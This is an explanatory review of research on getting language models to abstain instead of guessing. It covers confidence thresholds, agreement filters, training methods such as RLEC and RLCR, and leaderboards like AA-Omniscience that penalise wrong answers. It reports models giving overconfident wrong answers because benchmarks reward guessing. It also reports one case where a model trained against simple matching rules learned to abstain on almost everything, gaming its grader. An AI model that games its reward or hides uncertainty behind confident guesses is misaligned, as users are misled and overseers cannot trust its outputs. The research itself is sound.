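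Models don't reliably make that comparison themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models very hard academic questions with penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The models almost never abstained, even when told to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then applied the optimal threshold to the models' stated probabilities. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to −0.004, where always abstaining scores 0. All ten models improved, but they still scored below 0 because their stated probabilities were too high.

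A model's confidence score may sometimes reflect its inclination to answer more than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), one confidence measure for Gemma 3 on SimpleQA varied strongly with whether the model abstained (effect size 0.351) and hardly at all with whether it was right (0.002). Using a threshold on that measure to decide when the model should abstain would mostly repeat the decisions it already makes.

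Setting an outside threshold also requires questions with known answers. Moon asked models whether their own answers were true, used such questions to convert each response into a probability, and applied the threshold to that probability. With a target of 50%, this clearly beat the prompt that offered "I abstain". But when Moon set the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, it did worse than the prompt at a target of 75%. Moon also cites a result from Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for one penalty beat an outside threshold at high penalties, while a single model that had to adapt to the penalty responded weakly to it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that existing evidence doesn't settle whether a developer should train the answering model or filter its answers.

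*CalibraRL* trains the model to decide when to abstain. A right answer scores about 1 point and a wrong one about −1, less a Brier penalty based on the probability the model assigned to its own words. An abstention scores between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on whether the model's other responses to the question were right. If two of them are right and four are wrong, abstaining scores about 0.27. A guess with a 30% chance of being right (q = 0.3) and matching confidence scores about −0.5 on average, so this reward favours "I don't know". *CalibraRL* reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average across two models and three datasets. But it keeps the abstention instruction in the prompt, so the model's behaviour without that instruction is unknown.

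Kalai and colleagues tested a filter that needs neither training nor an instruction to abstain. The model answers a plain question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right (q = 0.3), two independent answers are both right only 9% of the time, so the system will usually abstain unless the model keeps making the same mistake. The table gives rounded results on SimpleQA. Its figures for wrong answers are calculated from the scores with and without a penalty.

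| Model | Right, plain | Right, filtered | Wrong, plain | Wrong, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

This is the clearest evidence that a system can abstain by default on plain questions without losing most of its right answers. However, the system needs three calls to the model instead of one, and the model itself is no more cautious than before. A developer could try to train this caution into the model by replacing the withheld answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuning it on the plain questions with the filtered responses. R-Tuning did something similar with answers marked right or wrong, and in one test its model declined most of the school mathematics problems. No one has tested whether responses filtered for agreement would teach better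 judgement.

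## Why is the approach not widely used in deployed systems?

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training rewards, so a company could use any of these designs, or train its chatbot on stated confidence targets, without outsiders knowing. Public evidence doesn't show that instruction-conditioned training is standard practice, though a particular model may have been trained this way. The reasons below explain why the method might be rare, but they don't prove that it is.

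### What companies have made public

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contains the ranking mentioned earlier, which puts a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, call the Model Spec a "north star" and say that the company keeps adjusting its systems to match it more closely. The document describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and not the training that produces it, so one can't tell from the ranking whether any training prompt mentions the penalty for an error.

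Anthropic has published a "net score" for factual questions, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a target of 50%. Kalai and colleagues take their example of the score from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the company also used the score for that model. On an internal set of difficult questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. A company that measures its models this way has a reason to train them not to guess, but the score doesn't show how Anthropic trains its models.

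A model successfully trained on stated penalties should answer fewer questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini answered about 69% of the questions whether the penalty was 1 point or 100. This evidence is slight and indirect, but OpenAI had probably not trained that model on stated penalties, or had tried without much success. Newer models may behave differently.

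Showing that an obstacle exists is easier than showing that it influenced a company's decision. The table ranks the proposed reasons by strength of evidence.

| Proposed reason | What it hinders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The first claimed success with stated targets dates from October 2026 | This method | Strong: a published failure, then one success on two models |
| Most benchmarks score an abstention as a failure | Abstention in general | Strong on the scoring, but its effect on companies is an inference |
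| Users rarely state a threshold | This method | Moderate: its proponents concede the point but give no usage data |
| Cautious models withhold some right answers | Abstention in general | Moderate: several measurements, mostly on small models |
| Checking open-ended answers is expensive | Any training on facts | Weak: one company's estimate |

### A method with a short record

Kalai and colleagues proposed stated targets in September 2025, and Wu and colleagues reported a failed attempt to train on them that December. The paper by He and colleagues, from ByteDance's Seed research group and two universities, is dated 26 October 2026. Before then, a company that wanted to release a model with this behaviour would have had to solve the problem itself.

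The method has worked on two open models, the larger with 30 billion parameters. The code is public, so other groups can try it on bigger models. This short record doesn't fully explain why the approach isn't widely used, because training with a fixed penalty had already worked, for example in TruthRL (2025).

A company might also have to change its reinforcement learning to adopt the method. RLEC works only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. He and colleagues cite some studies that found the division makes training more stable or lets a model learn from fewer samples, and others that found removing it reduces overconfidence. In their own tests, removing it did not consistently improve or harm the accuracy of the answers. The change therefore seems acceptable, but a company would still have to check how it affects everything else the model learns in the same training run.

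Companies also had an alternative in RLCR, which Damani and colleagues published in 2025. It trains a model to state a calibrated probability that its answer is correct, and software can then apply any threshold. To compare the two methods, He and colleagues withheld RLCR's answers whenever the stated probability fell below the target. The table gives averages over their eight test sets. A smaller shortfall from the target and a higher score are better.

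| Model | Method | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | RLCR | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4 billion parameters | RLEC | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30 billion parameters | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30 billion parameters | RLEC | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLEC stayed closer to its targets than RLCR at both model sizes but earned a lower score with the smaller model. When the two larger models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. RLEC could abstain more often when the target was very high, which could matter where errors do serious harm. It also responded to changes of 0.01 in the target, whereas the RLCR model gave its probabilities only in steps of 0.1, but probably few products need to treat a target of 61% differently from one of 62%.

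### Users who don't state a threshold

Users rarely state a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues count this as an advantage of closed rubrics, which resemble the questions people ask. They give no figures, but the claim seems plausible.

If a model abstains only when the prompt tells it to, and few prompts do, users will see little benefit. Suppose one question in a thousand comes with a threshold, and the model follows the conditional policy from the earlier example, with 39 errors per 100 plain questions and 3 per 100 instructed ones. Over 100,000 questions, it would make 38,964 errors, compared with 39,000 if it could not abstain at all.

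If users don't state a threshold, a developer can put one in the system prompt. This works for as long as the instruction stays there, but someone has to choose the threshold, and OpenAI's ranking doesn't supply one. A company that picks a single threshold for all its users also gains little from a model that can follow any threshold, since it could train with the matching penalty and leave the instruction out. Training on many stated thresholds makes more sense for a company that sells many businesses access to the same model, since a quiz app and a law firm will want different levels of caution.

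### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Despite both obstacles, a company could still make its models more cautious by other means, but Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks discourage this. They examined four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, and found that these used ten different evaluations, three of which appeared on two leaderboards. The evaluations cover exam questions, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

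| Leaderboard | Evaluations | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | A little on WildBench, virtually none on the rest |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | Virtually none |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Even WildBench, a benchmark that uses real conversations, may favour guessing. Another language model grades the replies out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer that is partly made up.

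The survey is small and covers only headline leaderboards. HELM as a whole includes hundreds of evaluations, some of which reward "I don't know". In one test of bias, the prompt describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that one can't tell. The evaluations in use have also changed since 2025. In November 2026, the main index of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* contained none of the ten evaluations in its original form. But several of the newer tests, including a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, still score each attempt as a success or a failure.

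Kalai and colleagues used the filter described earlier, which abstains when a model's two answers disagree, to show how such scoring could affect a company's choices. On plain SimpleQA questions, the filter reduced errors but also lowered accuracy (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, for example), so a company that judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

They then repeated the test with the scoring stated in the prompt. Each score below is the average per question.

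| Model | L = 0, no filter | L = 0, filter | L = 1, no filter | L = 1, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With an open rubric, the filter improved every score, so a company would have no reason to reject it. At L = 0, however, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the filter was changed to choose the better of the two answers. The small accuracy gain there came from giving the model a second attempt, not from abstaining.

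The filter also helps when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to the plain questions without telling the models, the filter raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21. The open rubric adds a way for one model to do well both with and without a penalty.

The experiment shows an incentive, but companies don't always follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is less accurate than the older o4-mini on plain SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues argue in their explainer for OpenAI that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing. Their opinion deserves some weight because they work close to these decisions, but they don't describe a case in which a company dropped a more cautious model because of its benchmark scores.

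### A leaderboard that penalises errors

Some leaderboards do penalise errors. In November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced one in *AA-Omniscience*. They cited the preprint by Kalai and his co-authors. Models were given 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects and could not look anything up. They earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and got 0 for an abstention or a partly correct answer. The reported score is the average multiplied by 100.

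The original prompt asked models to admit when they didn't know, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This is close to an open rubric, but it doesn't state the points for each outcome. A model with a 40% chance of being right should abstain under this scoring, but the prompt doesn't include enough information to work that out. The results also measure only instructed abstention, so they don't show what the same models do when the instruction is absent.

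When the test began, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues recognise this as a weakness and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. By autumn 2026, the top score had reached 44, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy and launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. Its results aren't directly comparable with the old ones. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

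The table shows a model's knowledge and its caution separately. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from the others.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
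| GPT-5 (high) | Original, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored far higher than Claude 4.1 Opus on the original test because it knew more, but it was more likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable and less than a quarter as many wrong ones. Fable leads by about 9 points in accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Carbon leads by 8, and it would lead at any penalty above roughly half a point. Carbon's result shows that a leading developer can build a model that abstains readily when instructed, whatever the general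 obstacles, but not whether Google used instruction-conditioned training to do it.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its main index, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, since they argue that an extra hallucination test is not enough. According to VentureBeat, accuracy and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of version 4 of the index. In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10% and the absence of hallucinations for 5%.

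That 5% still discourages guessing. With 59% right answers and a hallucination rate of 11%, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 5.9 points for accuracy and 4.5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it guessed at every question it had left unanswered, with a 10% chance of being right each time, it would gain about 0.4 points for accuracy. But it would lose all 4.5 points for avoiding hallucinations, because a model that answers everything has a hallucination rate of about 100%. On the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which counts for 10% of the index, guessing at unanswered questions could only raise its score.

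Artificial Analysis penalises invented facts in longer work too. In its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, a document that meets every other requirement scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. Since submitting no document also scores zero, this encourages a model to leave out a doubtful claim but not to decline the whole task.

### The price of caution

Abstaining can make a model less helpful. In the abstention experiments described earlier, between about a sixth and a half of the withheld answers would have been right. However, those figures come from small models and don't show how users weigh a missing answer against a wrong one. A company that sells a general chatbot may well judge that trade-off differently from one that sells medical software.

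A tentative answer, such as "I would guess 1974", may also be better than abstaining because it gives the user something to check. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining are deliberately simple and don't capture such replies. In an example from the grading instructions for *AA-Omniscience*, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues count this reply as not attempted, although Ginet is correct.

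Abstention is less important for questions that a model could answer by searching the web, though some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. The model would still need to recognize when it is unsure in order to decide when to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that misjudge their own knowledge use search tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when needed. A company might therefore prefer to train a model to search when it is unsure and say "I don't know" only if the search fails.

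Longer answers are expensive to grade. A program can check a birthday against a list, but a biography may contain dozens of claims, and the developer needs an expert or a language model that searches the web to check each one. Cheaper graders are risky. Kalai and colleagues note that language models sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions as correct even in mathematics. When Wei and colleagues tried grading with simple matching rules, their model learned to abstain on almost everything.

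*Features as Rewards* shows how much the cost of training can depend on how claims are judged. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. It judged the claims with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, and about 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge, the same money would have paid for 3 to 5 steps, so the full run would have cost roughly $180,000 to $300,000.

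Goodfire is promoting its own method, so it has an interest in making the usual one look expensive. Even the higher figure is small for a company that spends billions on computing, although training a much larger model would cost more. Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations with its probes, but attributes only about 10 percentage points of that to the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Most of the rest came from corrections and retractions inserted while the model was writing. The expense would be the same with or without an instruction in the prompt. A company can avoid it by training abstention on short questions with known answers, as He and colleagues did, but the caution would then have to carry over to long answers.
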